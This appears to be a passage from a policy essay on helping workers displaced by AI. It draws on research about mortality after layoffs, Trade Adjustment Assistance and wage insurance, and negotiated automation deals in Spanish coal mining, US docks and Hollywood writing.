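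Sullivan and von Wachter give good reasons to consider lost income before lost purpose as an explanation for these deaths. The men's long-run earnings fell by 15 to 20 per cent. Based on the correlation between earnings and survival in the same data, a loss of that size could explain 50 to 75 per cent of the long-run increase in deaths, and less steady earnings could explain another 20 to 25 per cent. Workers with bigger losses in pay also had bigger increases in mortality. Because the estimate relies on correlations, it does not prove that lost income caused the deaths. It also covers only the long run. Deaths spiked in the first year, when earnings, employment and security had all collapsed together. Sullivan and von Wachter could not separate the effects of these losses, though they think acute stress is a likely cause of the spike.

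European evidence helps a little here, because displaced workers in Europe usually keep their health insurance and often lose less pay. Bloemen, Hochguertel and Zweerink (2018) found in *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality* that, among older Dutch men with steady careers, losing a job when a firm closed raised the chance of dying within five years by 0.60 percentage points, apparently through stress and changes in how the men lived. Sullivan and von Wachter cite a Swedish study that found extra deaths for up to four years and a Finnish one that found none. Better insurance and benefits seem to help, but they don't seem to solve the problem reliably.

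It matters for AI whether these deaths follow from losing any job or a factory job in particular. In *Trading Goods for Lives*, Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Shi (2026) studied the North American Free Trade Agreement of 1994, which exposed some American areas to cheaper goods from Mexico. In an area with average exposure, yearly mortality rose by 0.68 per cent over the next fifteen years. They then compared how deaths changed in several local downturns for each one-percentage-point fall in the share of people in work.

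| Cause of the fall in employment | Change in local mortality |
|---|---|
| Imports from Mexico | +1.4% |
| Imports from China | +1.5% |
| Great Recession, manufacturing jobs | +1.4% |
| Great Recession, all other jobs | −1.1% |

Unlike the recession of 2007 to 2009, trade destroyed mostly factory jobs. Finkelstein and colleagues suggest that manufacturing workers lose more because their jobs paid well, were more often unionised and lasted longer, so their next job is a bigger step down. They found that the pattern does not simply reflect the number of men in their prime working years in factories.

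The last row of the table covers deaths among everyone in the area, so it does not show that losing an office job is harmless or even healthy. When recessions reduce deaths, most of the people saved are elderly and had no job to lose. A town's pensioners could be living longer while its laid-off insurance staff were doing badly. The comparison does suggest that AI layoffs in offices are unlikely to repeat the rise in deaths seen in factory towns, unless the lost jobs were also hard to match elsewhere. Denise's job, with its seniority and pension, looks more like the factory jobs in that respect than like most jobs in shops or restaurants.

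### What people in Pikeville were ashamed of

Researchers have to talk to laid-off people at length to learn what they think has happened to them, because death rates don't measure it. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild did this for her book *Stolen Pride* (2024) in Pikeville, a small Kentucky city that had lost most of its coal jobs. She spoke to former miners retraining for technology jobs, young people who could not see a future there, prisoners and town leaders. She thinks of pride as the skin of the self, the part of a person that feels how others see them.

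In *Pride, shame, and what Democrats must say to rural Americans* (2024), an interview in The Ink, Hochschild recalls talking to a miner's daughter whose family of eight went on welfare when her father was laid off. "He would have rather broken his leg than go on welfare," the daughter said. The family drove to a distant shop so that nobody they knew would see them paying with food stamps, the government vouchers for groceries. But she was also proud of how well they had coped, and not ashamed of having been poor.

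A broken leg would have kept him off work just as the layoff did, and hurt him as well, but it would have given him a reason for not working that nobody could hold against him. The German pensioners seem to have gained a similar reason when they reached retirement age.

The story also complicates the case for cash, because the family hid the welfare that fed them. Most of the shame came from the form the help took, since everyone in the queue could see the voucher at the till and know where the money came from. The same sum paid into a bank account as a miner's pension, or as a share in the company's profits, would have bought the same groceries with much less shame.

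People in Pikeville often blamed themselves when they became worse off. Hochschild calls this the pride paradox. Publishers Weekly's review of the book describes it as a tension between shrinking opportunities and the belief that success or failure reflects a person's own abilities. Someone who took full credit for a good wage when the mines were hiring has to take the blame when they close. Others turned the shame outwards, according to The American Prospect (2024). For those who blame themselves, a payment without explanation might even confirm the suspicion that they had failed. A public statement from the employer or the government that the pit closed for reasons unrelated to how well anyone worked would at least contradict that suspicion. A worker displaced by AI has lost her job for a reason that isn't her fault, but she may also wonder whether the work was ever as difficult as she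 thought.

Interviews like these can show what a loss means to people, but they are a poor guide to how common that experience is. Hochschild chose whom to speak to and which remarks to print, and a miner who moved to Ohio and didn't mind leaving Pikeville was less likely to appear. Her interviewees may also have learned from politicians or the news how to describe their shame. *What's the Matter with Kentucky?*, a critical review, argues that a ground-level report tells only half the story and asks whether Donald Trump's supporters are "found—or made".

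People also tend to remember the past as better than it was. The miner's daughter was describing her childhood, and families that got through hard times often remember how well they coped. Some of what people in former industrial towns mourn was never available to everyone who lived there. The American Prospect recounts that Ruth Mullins, a 73-year-old Black retired civil servant in Pikeville, went to an integrated high school but was still excluded in everyday life, including on a painful school trip in 1963. Redress designed to bring back the old town would offer her less than it would offer the miners.

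The most serious objection is that much of what people call lost dignity is lost income. A father with savings does not need food stamps, so he does not have to hide them. Hochschild says that many poor people have two problems, being poor and being ashamed of it. Relieving the poverty would often relieve a good part of the shame. But the German retirement results are hard to explain by income alone, so some of the shame probably outlasts the poverty. I would not put a number on how much, since we can't get one from the interviews and the result from the model with the 0.96 in it is exaggerated.

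### Office workers in many cities

Most of this evidence comes from towns that depended on one industry, but the workers AI affects first do not live in such towns. *AI versus the China Shock*, by the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, compares exposure to AI with exposure to Chinese imports. The ten commuting zones hit hardest by Chinese imports had 5.8 times the average exposure, while the ten most exposed to AI have only 1.2 times the average, because every city has accountants, claims handlers and customer service staff. Workers whose jobs consist largely of tasks that AI could speed up also earn more than the factory workers did, and most have a degree, whereas most of the factory workers had at most finished high school.

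The Economic Innovation Group draws a reassuring conclusion from the China shock because better-paid and better-educated workers came through it well. Over the following sixteen years, the lowest-paid third of exposed factory workers lost the equivalent of 1.2 years' earnings, while the best-paid third lost almost nothing.

But the best-paid workers escaped largely by moving to firms and industries that still wanted their skills. If AI can do Denise's job at one insurer, it can do it at the others, and a degree helps less when the jobs it leads to are exposed too. The exposure measure is probably too low for the systems companies can buy today, because it relies on what human reviewers and an early version of GPT-4 judged that AI could do. Economic Innovation Group considers the case in which AI displaces most of its broadest exposed group, 27 per cent of workers, at once. It thinks this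 is unlikely, mainly because data centres take time to build, and expects that such a shock would come with rapid growth and make interest-rate cuts more effective.

Spreading the layoffs across many cities would spare people some of what the mill towns suffered. When Denise's department closes, her local library keeps its borrowers, the shops stay open and her house holds its value. But her neighbours still have jobs, which may make losing hers harder to bear. Hetschko and colleagues cite British research that found a smaller gap in well-being between people with and without work where regional unemployment was high, and Swiss research that found a smaller gap in places with a weaker work ethic. In a prosperous suburb, Denise would have to explain why she was out of work, which she wouldn't have to do in a coal town after the pit closed.

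## Aid to workers who lost jobs to trade

From 1962 to 2022 the United States ran a programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), for people who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. It paid for retraining, extended unemployment benefit and, for some older workers, made up part of the difference when a new job paid less than the old one. It began as part of a bargain between President Kennedy, who wanted lower tariffs, and the unions, which wanted something for the members those tariffs would hurt. Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, judges the programme harshly, mainly because it missed most of the people it was meant to help. The best recent studies of the workers it did reach are much more favourable.

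### From a petition to a payment

A worker could not get TAA simply by losing a job. In its later years the programme worked like this:

1. Three or more workers from one workplace, their union, their employer or a state agency sent a petition to the Department of Labor. The form asked for little more than names, addresses and phone numbers.
2. One of twenty to thirty investigators took the case and gathered evidence from the firm, its customers and the union. The workplace qualified if it had lost sales to imports, if its owner had moved production abroad, or if it had suffered as a supplier or customer of a firm in one of those positions.
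3. If the investigator approved the petition, the department certified the workplace, and everyone who lost a job there in the relevant period could apply for benefits through a state office.
4. Each worker could then take a course at public expense and draw unemployment benefit for up to 130 weeks, instead of the usual 26. From the age of 50, a worker could choose wage insurance instead, which required no training.

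Denise would have failed at the second step because her insurer bought software, so she would have received only ordinary unemployment benefit. If the insurer had instead moved the claims department overseas, her group could have qualified for TAA after the same loss in the years when the program covered service workers, which Congress first allowed in 2009. Investigators found it hard to separate jobs lost to trade from jobs lost to technology, since a factory that faced new imports might have bought new machines in the same years.

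Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) was small. In 2021 it spent $441 million on 21,286 people, or about $20,700 each. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* reports that spending stayed below $1 billion a year even in 2010 and 2011, when around 200,000 people a year received services (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024). Chinese imports may have eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. Yet Leibenluft reports that TAA covered only about 130,000 workers a year from 2004 to 2006, and that fewer than 50,000 a year began training.

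Fewer than half of the workers entitled to Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) benefits in 2012 took them up, according to Lake and Millimet's *An Empirical Analysis of Trade-Related Redistribution* (2014). In *How Are Workers Compensated Following Trade Liberalization?*, Kim and Pelc attribute this to the programme's design, since people who had just lost their jobs had to hear of it, find others to petition with and believe that it was worth the trouble. After import shocks of the same size, fewer people petitioned in districts whose members of Congress spoke or voted against TAA, and more seem to have ended up on disability payments. An earlier study estimated that each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker brought an area $8 per head in disability benefits and 23 cents in TAA. Kim and Pelc used the petitions themselves and found that TAA responded 1.7 to 3.3 times as strongly, which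 is still less than a dollar per head.

Approval also depended heavily on who was in office. The programme approved none of the 26 applications it received in its first six years. It approved 81 per cent of claims in 1980 and fewer than 15 per cent in 1981 and 1982, under a new administration that wanted to abolish it.

Congress let the programme's authority lapse in the middle of 2022, and the Department of Labor has accepted no new petitions since 1 July of that year. People whose workplaces it had already certified have a lifelong right to training. *TAA Termination Impacts* (2024), a government fact sheet, reports that the programme has served more than 5 million people since 1974, of whom 3,110 were still receiving services in September 2023. The department's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* requests $28.8 million, compared with the $466 million Congress provided for 2023.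 Most of the requested money would pay for state offices to stay ready to serve people who may never apply, such as the 1,200 who lost their jobs when a U.S. Steel plant closed in 2016 and can still ask for training. The whole country received $23,300 for wage insurance in the 2025 financial year. The department now wants to serve these workers through its general training system.

### What retraining did

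For decades, official evaluations found that TAA did little for people's earnings. The best known, published in 2012 by the research firm Mathematica for the Department of Labor, matched participants with similar unemployed people and followed both groups for four years. By the end, participants earned almost as much as the comparison group, but they had not made up for the earnings they lost while training. The evaluators put the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant. They also acknowledged that participants had trained during the Great Recession, that four years might be too short, and that matching may have missed differences between people who enrol in TAA and those who don't.

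*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) avoids the last problem by comparing workers whose petitions went to lenient investigators with workers whose petitions went to strict ones. The department assigned petitions mostly according to investigators' workloads and their experience of an industry, and some investigators approved far more petitions than others. If two groups of machine operators lose their jobs in similar plants in the same year, the group with the more lenient investigator is more likely to get TAA, for a reason unrelated to the workers themselves. If workers with lenient investigators go on to earn more, the programme is the likely cause.

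Hyman followed about 300,000 displaced workers through census records. Workers in Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) gave up roughly $10,000 of income while they trained, but ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers without it. A third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from more time employed. In areas with high unemployment, TAA also made people about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labour market and 28 points more likely to change industry. That is encouraging because Autor and colleagues found that workers in the areas hardest hit by Chinese imports tended to stay put.

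The gain in yearly earnings faded, though, and was gone by the tenth year. It faded only in states where courses were short, so Hyman suspects that brief vocational courses taught skills that soon became outdated. This should concern anyone planning courses for people displaced by AI, because AI may also make their new skills outdated sooner.

Two years of training and income support under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) cost about $50,000 per worker, roughly what the worker gained. Hyman estimates the annual return on the total cost, including the earnings trainees gave up, at between 0 and 9.1 per cent. He considers this a lower bound, partly because some approved workers never used the benefits. But the estimate leaves out the possibility that employers laid off more people because they knew TAA would support them.

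The method measures TAA's effect only in borderline cases, where a lenient investigator would approve a petition and a strict one would reject it. It shows little about plants that clearly moved to Mexico, whose petitions any investigator would have approved. Some of the borderline plants had probably lost jobs to machines as well as imports, which makes the result slightly more relevant to AI.

### Wage insurance

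Say that Denise had earned $56,000 a year and that the best offer she gets is $40,000 on the front desk of a dental practice. Wage insurance under TAA paid half the gap between the old wage and the new one:

income = new wage + ½ × (old wage − new wage)

For Denise that would be an extra $8,000 a year, but the scheme paid at most $10,000 over two years. She would have $48,000 in the first year, $42,000 in the second and $40,000 after that. The scheme was open only to people whose new job paid $50,000 or less.

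Wage insurance began at 50, so Hyman, Kovak and Leive compared people who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with people who lost them just before. The two groups are otherwise alike in almost every way, but the rules for disability insurance also become easier at 50, which draws some people out of work and would hide part of the benefit of wage insurance. To correct for this, the researchers measured the same difference among workers whose petitions the department had denied, who faced the disability rules but had no wage insurance, and subtracted it from the first. The data covered 76,500 workers in 24 states and the District of Columbia who lost their jobs between 2009 and 2013.

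People eligible for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to be in work during the first two years than people just too young to qualify. The difference disappeared by the fourth year, but by then eligible people had earned over $18,000 more, not counting the payments themselves. Those just too young to qualify had earned an average of $68,630 over the four years. The extra taxes and the savings on unemployment benefit came to more than the scheme cost.

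Nearly all of the gain came from going back to work sooner. Eligible workers spent about four months less out of work over the four years than ineligible workers. They did not find better jobs or change industry or move house more often, and there was no sign that they accepted lower wages.

Recipients of wage insurance got about $5,600 each on average, but the offer of it raised earnings by about three times as much, even counting eligible people who never claimed. Part of the extra earnings replaced unemployment benefit, so households gained less than that. Earnings rose by more than the payments because wage insurance starts when a person takes a job, whereas unemployment benefit stops then. This makes a mediocre offer more attractive and the search for one more worthwhile. Speed matters because employers tend to make worse offers to people who have been out of work longer, and someone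 who holds out for her old salary may lose even the mediocre offer.

Hyman and colleagues did not measure well-being, but a quicker return to work probably improved it, as it did for the West German men who regained their life satisfaction when they found a new job. The state also kept wage insurance private by calculating and paying it without telling the new employer. Nobody at the dental practice would know that Denise received it, whereas the miner's family in Pikeville was anxious to hide its food stamps. The insurance would do little for Denise's standing, though, because she would be a beginner at the front desk.

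The scheme's rules affected its results. A Canadian trial paid 75 per cent of the gap between old and new wages, but only to people who found a full-time job within 26 weeks, and had modest effects. More than 40 per cent of the eligible Americans who went back to work took longer than that. In Virginia, Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021) found in *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* that wage insurance and TAA training may do about equally well in the long run. Training may therefore still suit younger workers, who have more years to use a new skill.

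The main doubt about using wage insurance for AI is whether it would work on a large scale. Fewer than 0.3 per cent of new claimants of unemployment benefit were eligible for the trade scheme, too few to crowd one another out or to tempt employers to cut pay. If AI displaced millions of people and the government insured all of them, they would compete for the same vacancies, and firms could offer less, knowing that the state would cover half the difference between the old wage and the new one. The scheme worked about as well where unemployment was high as where it was low, which is reassuring. But the places with high unemployment had lost factories, and the same kinds of work still existed elsewhere, which might not be true after AI displacement.

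### Aid and the demand for protection

By the 1970s American unions were calling Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) "burial insurance" because they saw it as a poor substitute for saving jobs. But it could have made lower tariffs easier to accept. Readers in the Creekstown experiment chose between assistance and import limits for an invented town, while TAA records show what happened in real towns.

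Kim and Pelc, in *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection*, found that counties where petitions for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) had succeeded made fewer requests for trade protection than other counties that imports had hit equally hard. Such protection includes antidumping duties, which are extra tariffs on goods that foreign firms sell at unfairly low prices. The pattern also held within the steel industry, which often requests these duties. Leibenluft adds that rejected petitions did not have the same effect, so the result is not simply due to some counties being better organised to file petitions.

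Voting followed a similar pattern. Ritchie and You, in *Trump and trade* (2021), found that Donald Trump, who campaigned against trade deals, had modestly less support in the 2016 primaries and general election where workers had received more trade aid. Kim and Pelc, in *How responsive is Trade Adjustment Assistance?* (2020), found that the areas where TAA responded least to imports moved further towards Trump. An earlier study by Yotam Margalit, summarised by Leibenluft, found that in 2004 voters punished the president's party more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for other job losses, and more still where the Labor Department had refused many applicants for aid.

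The aid also seems to have made members of Congress more willing to support trade deals. Lake and Millimet analysed over 4,600 votes in the House of Representatives on eleven free trade agreements between 2003 and 2011. A typical member was about three percentage points more likely to vote for an agreement when district workers' chance of receiving TAA and the amount they stood to receive were each one standard deviation higher. The agreement with Central America passed by two votes, and Lake and Millimet calculate that cutting expected aid by about a quarter of a standard deviation would have defeated it. This explains why unions resented the programme, which made it easier for Congress to pass deals that cost their members jobs.

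Kim and Pelc's own work on take-up exposes a weakness in all of this evidence on counties. If politicians who favour TAA encourage people to apply for it, a county may receive more aid because it already leans towards the party that supports it. Controlling for past voting helps, but researchers can't control for everything that makes counties differ politically.

Balcazar and Lee (2025), in *Bureaucratic Constraints on Supporting International Integration*, avoid much of this problem by studying delay. The law gave investigators 40 days to decide, but in 2009 they took an average of 153. Between 1991 and 2019, 192 investigators handled 56,777 petitions. An investigator at the 75th percentile for slowness took about 120 days longer on a petition than one at the 25th. Officials said they assigned cases without regard to a company's location, and the researchers found no link between an investigator's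 slowness and local conditions, so it was in effect chance that gave some counties slow investigators.

In counties that happened to get slow investigators, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose more between earlier elections and 2016. The effect was larger where unions negotiated more contracts, probably because word of the delays spread through the unions. Balcazar and Lee also found, in surveys of more than 200,000 people, that union members in places with slow investigators were less favourable to American involvement abroad and to the sitting president. These members trusted the government less, especially not to waste money. People outside unions showed no such change. This is the best evidence that the way a government runs its aid affects politics, because luck, not local politics, decided who waited.

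Hertling and Bisbee (2023), in *Free Trade Attitudes and the Vote*, used a panel survey that asked 5,900 American adults the same questions on trade in 2011, 2016 and 2020, and linked their answers to layoffs at firms whose workers had applied for TAA. People more exposed to these layoffs became more hostile to trade, but this change had hardly any connection with how they voted for president, even in 2016. Party loyalty counted for much more. Following individuals has a clear advantage over using county figures, which cannot show whether a shift in votes came from laid-off workers, their neighbours or people who moved in later.

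Both results can be right. Hertling and Bisbee measured exposure to layoffs, not whether aid came or how long it took. They also tested only one route, from a layoff to an opinion on trade to a vote. Slow aid could move votes by another route, by convincing people that the government is useless, which fits what the union members said in the surveys. A shift of one voter in a hundred is enough to matter in a close election, but it could easily be too small to detect in a panel of this size. Their result is still a reason not to expect aid to change many votes.

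TAA offered money, training and advice, but no public thanks and no say in the trade deals. It seems to have somewhat reduced demand for trade protection where workers received it, which counts against the view that material help can't soften a backlash. But petitions handled by slow investigators led to the same benefits as those handled by fast ones, and the delay alone reduced support for the government. Lack of money surely explains some of this, since a family may run out while waiting five months for a decision. But union members also reacted, and most of them had probably not lost a job themselves. They seem to have judged the government by how it treated people like them. Imports also gave voters foreigners to blame, which automation does not, so aid for people displaced by AI may have weaker political effects.

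### The proposals of 2026

The closest successor to TAA would restore it for the workers it used to serve. In March 2026, 29 House Democrats introduced a bill to renew the program, and the bill remains in committee, according to LegiScan's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026). The bill would let a single worker file a petition, which would remove one of the obstacles that kept take-up low, but it would still cover only jobs lost to trade, so it would not help Denise.

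Third Way, a centrist think tank in Washington, would keep the part of TAA with the best results, including its age limit, but replace imports with AI as the qualifying cause. Its *AI Disruption Plan* proposes temporary federal payments to people over a certain age who have to take a lower-paid job because of AI, funded by the technology companies and owners of capital who profit from AI. Investigators would again have difficulty establishing why someone lost a job, and more so than with imports, because AI can reduce a department's workload without anyone announcing it. If blaming AI for job cuts led to a tax bill, fewer employers would mention it.

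Other proposals would support workers whatever the cause of their job loss. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* says "We don't need Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders." Because nobody knows yet which jobs will go, it prefers to strengthen unemployment insurance, which pays out whatever caused the layoff. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* also calls for support after a job loss of any kind. A general scheme would have paid Denise without an investigation, though it might have paid her less than a programme for her particular loss.

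Leibenluft takes a middle position. He would raise the minimum support for everyone who loses a job, and people displaced by AI could receive a supplement. He favors the higher minimum partly because he thinks it would be perverse to give a well-paid analyst displaced by AI far more than a cleaner laid off for some other reason. He would make workers in listed occupations eligible automatically, set a maximum number of days for a decision and accept that some help will go to people with a weaker claim. This would directly address the delays that Balcazar and Lee studied. He would also keep wage insurance for older workers and give displaced people more choice over their training, since TAA made them choose a course while they were still reeling from the layoff.

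The largest new sum of money comes from RAISE US, a nonprofit that a former Democratic commerce secretary and a former Republican governor set up in June 2026. It has more than $500 million for training and is starting in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026). Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Like Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), it relies on retraining, but it gives workers no legal right to help. At what TAA spent per person in 2021, $500 million would cover about 24,000 people, not many more than the number of job cuts that American employers blamed on AI in November 2026 alone.

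The economist Robert Litan first proposed a form of wage insurance in the 1980s, and he now offers a costed scheme in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. But any plan that bases payments on people's old wages would pay nothing to would-be trainees whom a company never hired. Only the training programmes among these proposals might reach them.

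## A say in the change: negotiated closures, bargaining and board seats

The American aid for workers hurt by imports gave them no say in the trade deals that cost them their jobs. Other workers have had a say when a mine closed or a machine arrived, but a say can mean three different arrangements. Under consultation, Denise's insurer would have told her department about the AI system months ahead, listened to the staff and then made the decision itself. Under bargaining, the staff could have withheld something the insurer needed, such as their help in setting up the system, until the two sides agreed on terms. Under shared control, the staff's elected representatives would have had votes on closing the department.

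### Closing Spain's coal mines

By 2017 Spanish coal mining employed fewer than 1,700 people directly and depended on subsidies. A European Union decision of 2010 allowed that aid only if uncompetitive mines closed by the end of 2018. The Socialist government that took office in June 2018 wanted to end coal mining anyway, and its minister for ecological transition, Teresa Ribera, spent six weeks negotiating with the mining companies, the unions and the provincial governments. In October they agreed to close 28 mines in Asturias, León and Teruel by the end of 2019. Bolet, Green and González-Eguino (2023), in *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy*, describe what the 1,677 miners and subcontractors who would lose their jobs got in return:

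- early retirement for miners over 48 or with 25 years' service;
- for younger miners, a €10,000 redundancy payment, 35 days' pay for each year of service and retraining for green industries;
- money for their towns to attract businesses and restore the land.

The government promised €250 million in support and investment for 2019 to 2027. The agreement became law in January 2019, and a week later the prime minister called an election for 28 April.

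The Socialists gained votes in most places that spring, so a rise in the coal towns proves nothing by itself. Bolet and colleagues therefore compared 108 coal municipalities with 416 others in the same three provinces, using the general elections of 2008, 2011, 2015, 2016 and 2019:

effect of the agreement = (change in the Socialist share in coal municipalities) − (change in the other municipalities)

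The estimated effect was 1.8 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 0.5 to 3. The method assumes that the gap between the two groups would have stayed the same without the agreement. That is reasonable because the gap held steady from 2008 to 2016, even as the Socialists lost many votes in both groups.

A gain of 1.8 points is small, but governments usually lose votes when jobs go. An earlier study found that the governing party's share fell by 1.6 points in Spanish municipalities where a company had moved work abroad. The Socialists did better despite closing the main local industry. But they had spent very little of the money by April 2019, so people were voting on a promise, and the result does not show how the towns felt five years later.

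### Did the unions win the votes, or the money?

Bolet and colleagues tried to find out why the coal towns rewarded the government. If the payments to miners explained it, the gain should have been larger where more residents were miners, and it wasn't. That test is weak, though, because it used 2011 census figures on miners and there were so few miners left. The agreement covered about 16 jobs per municipality, and in a town with 2,500 voters, a 1.8-point gain is 45 votes. The miners can't have produced that gain alone, but together with their partners, parents and grown-up children they could have produced a good part of it.

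The gain was also about 1.8 points larger in Asturias, where 31 per cent of mining workers belonged to a union, than in León and Teruel, where about 20 per cent did. Bolet and colleagues take this as a sign that the unions conveyed the message. But the comparison is between one province and two others, so anything else that set Asturias apart that year could have produced the same result. The evidence also weakened once the researchers adjusted for differences in age, education and unemployment.

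Their eleven interviews, with people who negotiated the deal or watched it happen, fill in some of the story. Union and business negotiators said that the protection for miners and the plans for new industry in the towns had won them over. Both had wanted a later closing date than they got, but they respected Ribera for being open about it from the start. A government official described the aim as "to win the trust of the actors by honesty". That is the nearest thing to recognition in these accounts. The unions held local meetings during and after the talks to explain the terms, and coal union representatives publicly endorsed the Socialists shortly before the vote. (People who made a deal have some reason to remember that the dealing mattered.)

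This evidence can't separate the effect of having a say from the effect of money, because every coal municipality got both. The union effect, if it is real, might come from the better terms the unions won or from their campaigning for the governing party, and neither requires anyone to have valued a say for its own sake. A clean test would offer the same terms to two similar groups of workers and let only one negotiate. Still, the study is useful evidence that a government can close an industry and keep its voters when it combines money for workers, a plan for their town and a seat in the talks.

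The unions had limited bargaining power. They could not keep uncompetitive mines open for long, so they bargained over the terms of closure. They could, however, withhold their endorsement, which a Socialist government with strong links to the unions wanted badly. Denise's insurer does not need anyone's votes, so her colleagues would have to find something else it wanted.

The Spanish deal would also be hard to copy on a large scale. The €250 million comes to about €149,000 for each job lost. At that rate, the 142,393 job cuts that American employers blamed on AI between January and November 2026 would cost about €21 billion. The plans for new industry, which the negotiators rated highly, also need a site near the displaced workers, and claims handlers live all over the country.

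### The West Coast dockers sell their rules

Dockers can disrupt a country's trade within days, so employers have to bargain with them about machines. In the best-known bargain, on 18 October 1960, the US West Coast dockers' union, led by Harry Bridges, gave up most of the rules that had kept more men at work than employers thought necessary.

Before then, dockers moved ships' cargo under restrictive work rules. A gang had eight men in the hold whether or not the job needed them. A load on the crane's sling could weigh no more than 2,100 pounds. When cargo arrived on a pallet, dockers often had to unload it onto the dock and then stack it again. According to Keesling's *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (1979), the union's leaders saw trucks and railways taking cargo away from the ships and concluded that new methods were coming anyway. In 1957 they decided to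 let the employers "buy out the property rights" that dockers had in these rules.

The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers use labour-saving machines, cut the minimum gang in the hold to four and set heavier loads, as long as no individual had to work at an onerous pace. In return, they paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million. The fund would top up a docker's weekly pay if machines reduced his hours, though not if trade fell, and it would pay for early retirement. If the money ran short, everyone's benefits would shrink in proportion. If dockers stopped work in breach of the agreement, the employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day.

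The annual payment came to about 5 per cent of what the employers spent on dock labour in 1960. By 1977 dockers were moving 5.6 times as many tons an hour. Cargo had nearly tripled, while the hours worked had halved, from 23.8 million to 12 million. Keesling puts the labour that employers saved over those years at nearly $4.1 billion, but comparing that with the $29 million fund is too harsh on the union. The $4.1 billion leaves out the cost of the machines and assumes that all the extra cargo would have come even if dockers had kept working at the old speed. The employers also paid into later funds, and the dockers who stayed did well, since the cost of an hour of dock labour rose from $4.13 to $15.53 while consumer prices roughly doubled.

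Protection for people whose work disappeared was much less durable. The 1966 contract raised the fund to $6.9 million a year and offered $13,000 to men who retired at 62 or older after 25 years' service, but it dropped the pay guarantee. In 1971 the dockers struck for 134 days, partly to get a guarantee back and partly to claim the work of packing containers. The 1972 settlement gave fully registered men 36 hours' pay a week, funded by a charge of $1 a ton on containers. A union that gives up work rules in return for a guarantee needs a way to enforce it afterwards, and these dockers had one because shipping still depended on their work.

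The 1960 deal also covered only men who were already fully registered. In *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, Carlsson and Stallone describe it as the union's submission to a speed-up and to a new division of the workforce into ranks. Lincoln Fairley, the union's research director at the time, viewed it more favorably. According to Air Freight News, he wrote in 1979 that dockers mostly accepted the new machines because they seemed inevitable and made the work easier. Both accounts can be true, because the men covered by the deal had lighter work and better pay, while a young man who would have joined them in 1970 found far fewer hours to share and no fund to draw on.

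### The East Coast dockers keep theirs

The dockers' union on the US East and Gulf coasts has tried to keep control over automation itself. In October 2024 it held its first coast-wide strike since 1977. The 45,000 dockers went back to work after three days with a promise of 62 per cent more pay over six years, which would take the top hourly wage from $39 to $63 (Wiseman, 2025). The two sides postponed the question of automation and settled it in January 2025, a week before the strike could resume. Nearly 99 per cent of the members who voted approved the contract, according to the International Longshoremen's Association (2025).

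The United States Maritime Alliance's *Master Contract* bans fully automated terminals and equipment until September 2030, and defines them as "devoid of human interaction". It also bans remotely operated cranes for unloading ships. For other new technology that affects jobs, it works like this:

1. The port employer writes to the union and describes the equipment, the staffing it needs and its effect on each craft.
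2. The employer and the local union have 120 days to agree on how to introduce it.
3. If they fail, a national committee with equal numbers from each side has 30 days to settle what remains.
4. If the committee also fails, the dispute goes to an arbitrator within 30 days, and the ruling binds both sides.

The union can delay a machine for most of a year, but it can't veto one unless the ban covers it. An employer who breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day into a fund for the dockers, and the union may refuse to work for an employer who won't admit the breach.

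The employers gained more freedom to use cranes that stack containers partly by themselves. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, written before the full text came out, reported that the union had won one extra job for every such crane, including those already in use. But under the signed contract, existing cranes keep their current staffing, and new ones need one operator each only while the terminal is serving both trucks and ships. When a terminal is only working a ship, local negotiators settle the number. Wiseman adds that even if ports protect today's jobs, they could need fewer dockers as they become more efficient.

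The dockers also share directly in the gains from an earlier technology, the shipping container. Since 1960 shippers have paid a royalty on container cargo that union members did not pack or unpack. Two of these royalties, at $1 a ton each, go to dockers as extra pay, and others help fund their health care and holidays. Labor Notes expected the new contract to bring dockers at the busiest ports tens of thousands of dollars more a year. Unlike severance, these payments last as long as containers are in use, but they go only to people who still work on the docks.

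### Hollywood writers and AI

Film and television writers were among the first workers to bargain over generative AI, after a 148-day strike in 2023, according to the Rutgers School of Management and Labor Relations. The Writers Guild of America East's *Artificial Intelligence* lists what they won. A studio can't make a writer use AI, but a writer may use it if the studio agrees. The studio must tell writers when material it gives them is AI-generated. Text from an AI system doesn't count as a writer's work or as source material, so a studio can't generate a screenplay and then pay a person the lower fee for rewriting it.

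These terms protect a writer's pay and credit once a studio hires her, but they don't require studios to hire writers, except for minimum numbers in some writers' rooms. The contract also left open whether studios could use scripts to train AI systems, though the union reserved the right to argue that they couldn't.

Payment for the use of their work to train AI was a key demand of the writers when their contract came up for renewal in 2026, but the studios refused it, as Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026) reports. The Writers Guild of America West's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* (2026) says that a studio must now notify the union when it licenses writers' work to train a commercial system. The union can ask to discuss the licence and any payment, but the studio can say no. The writers have an enforceable right to refuse the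 use of AI in their own writing, but only consultation on training.

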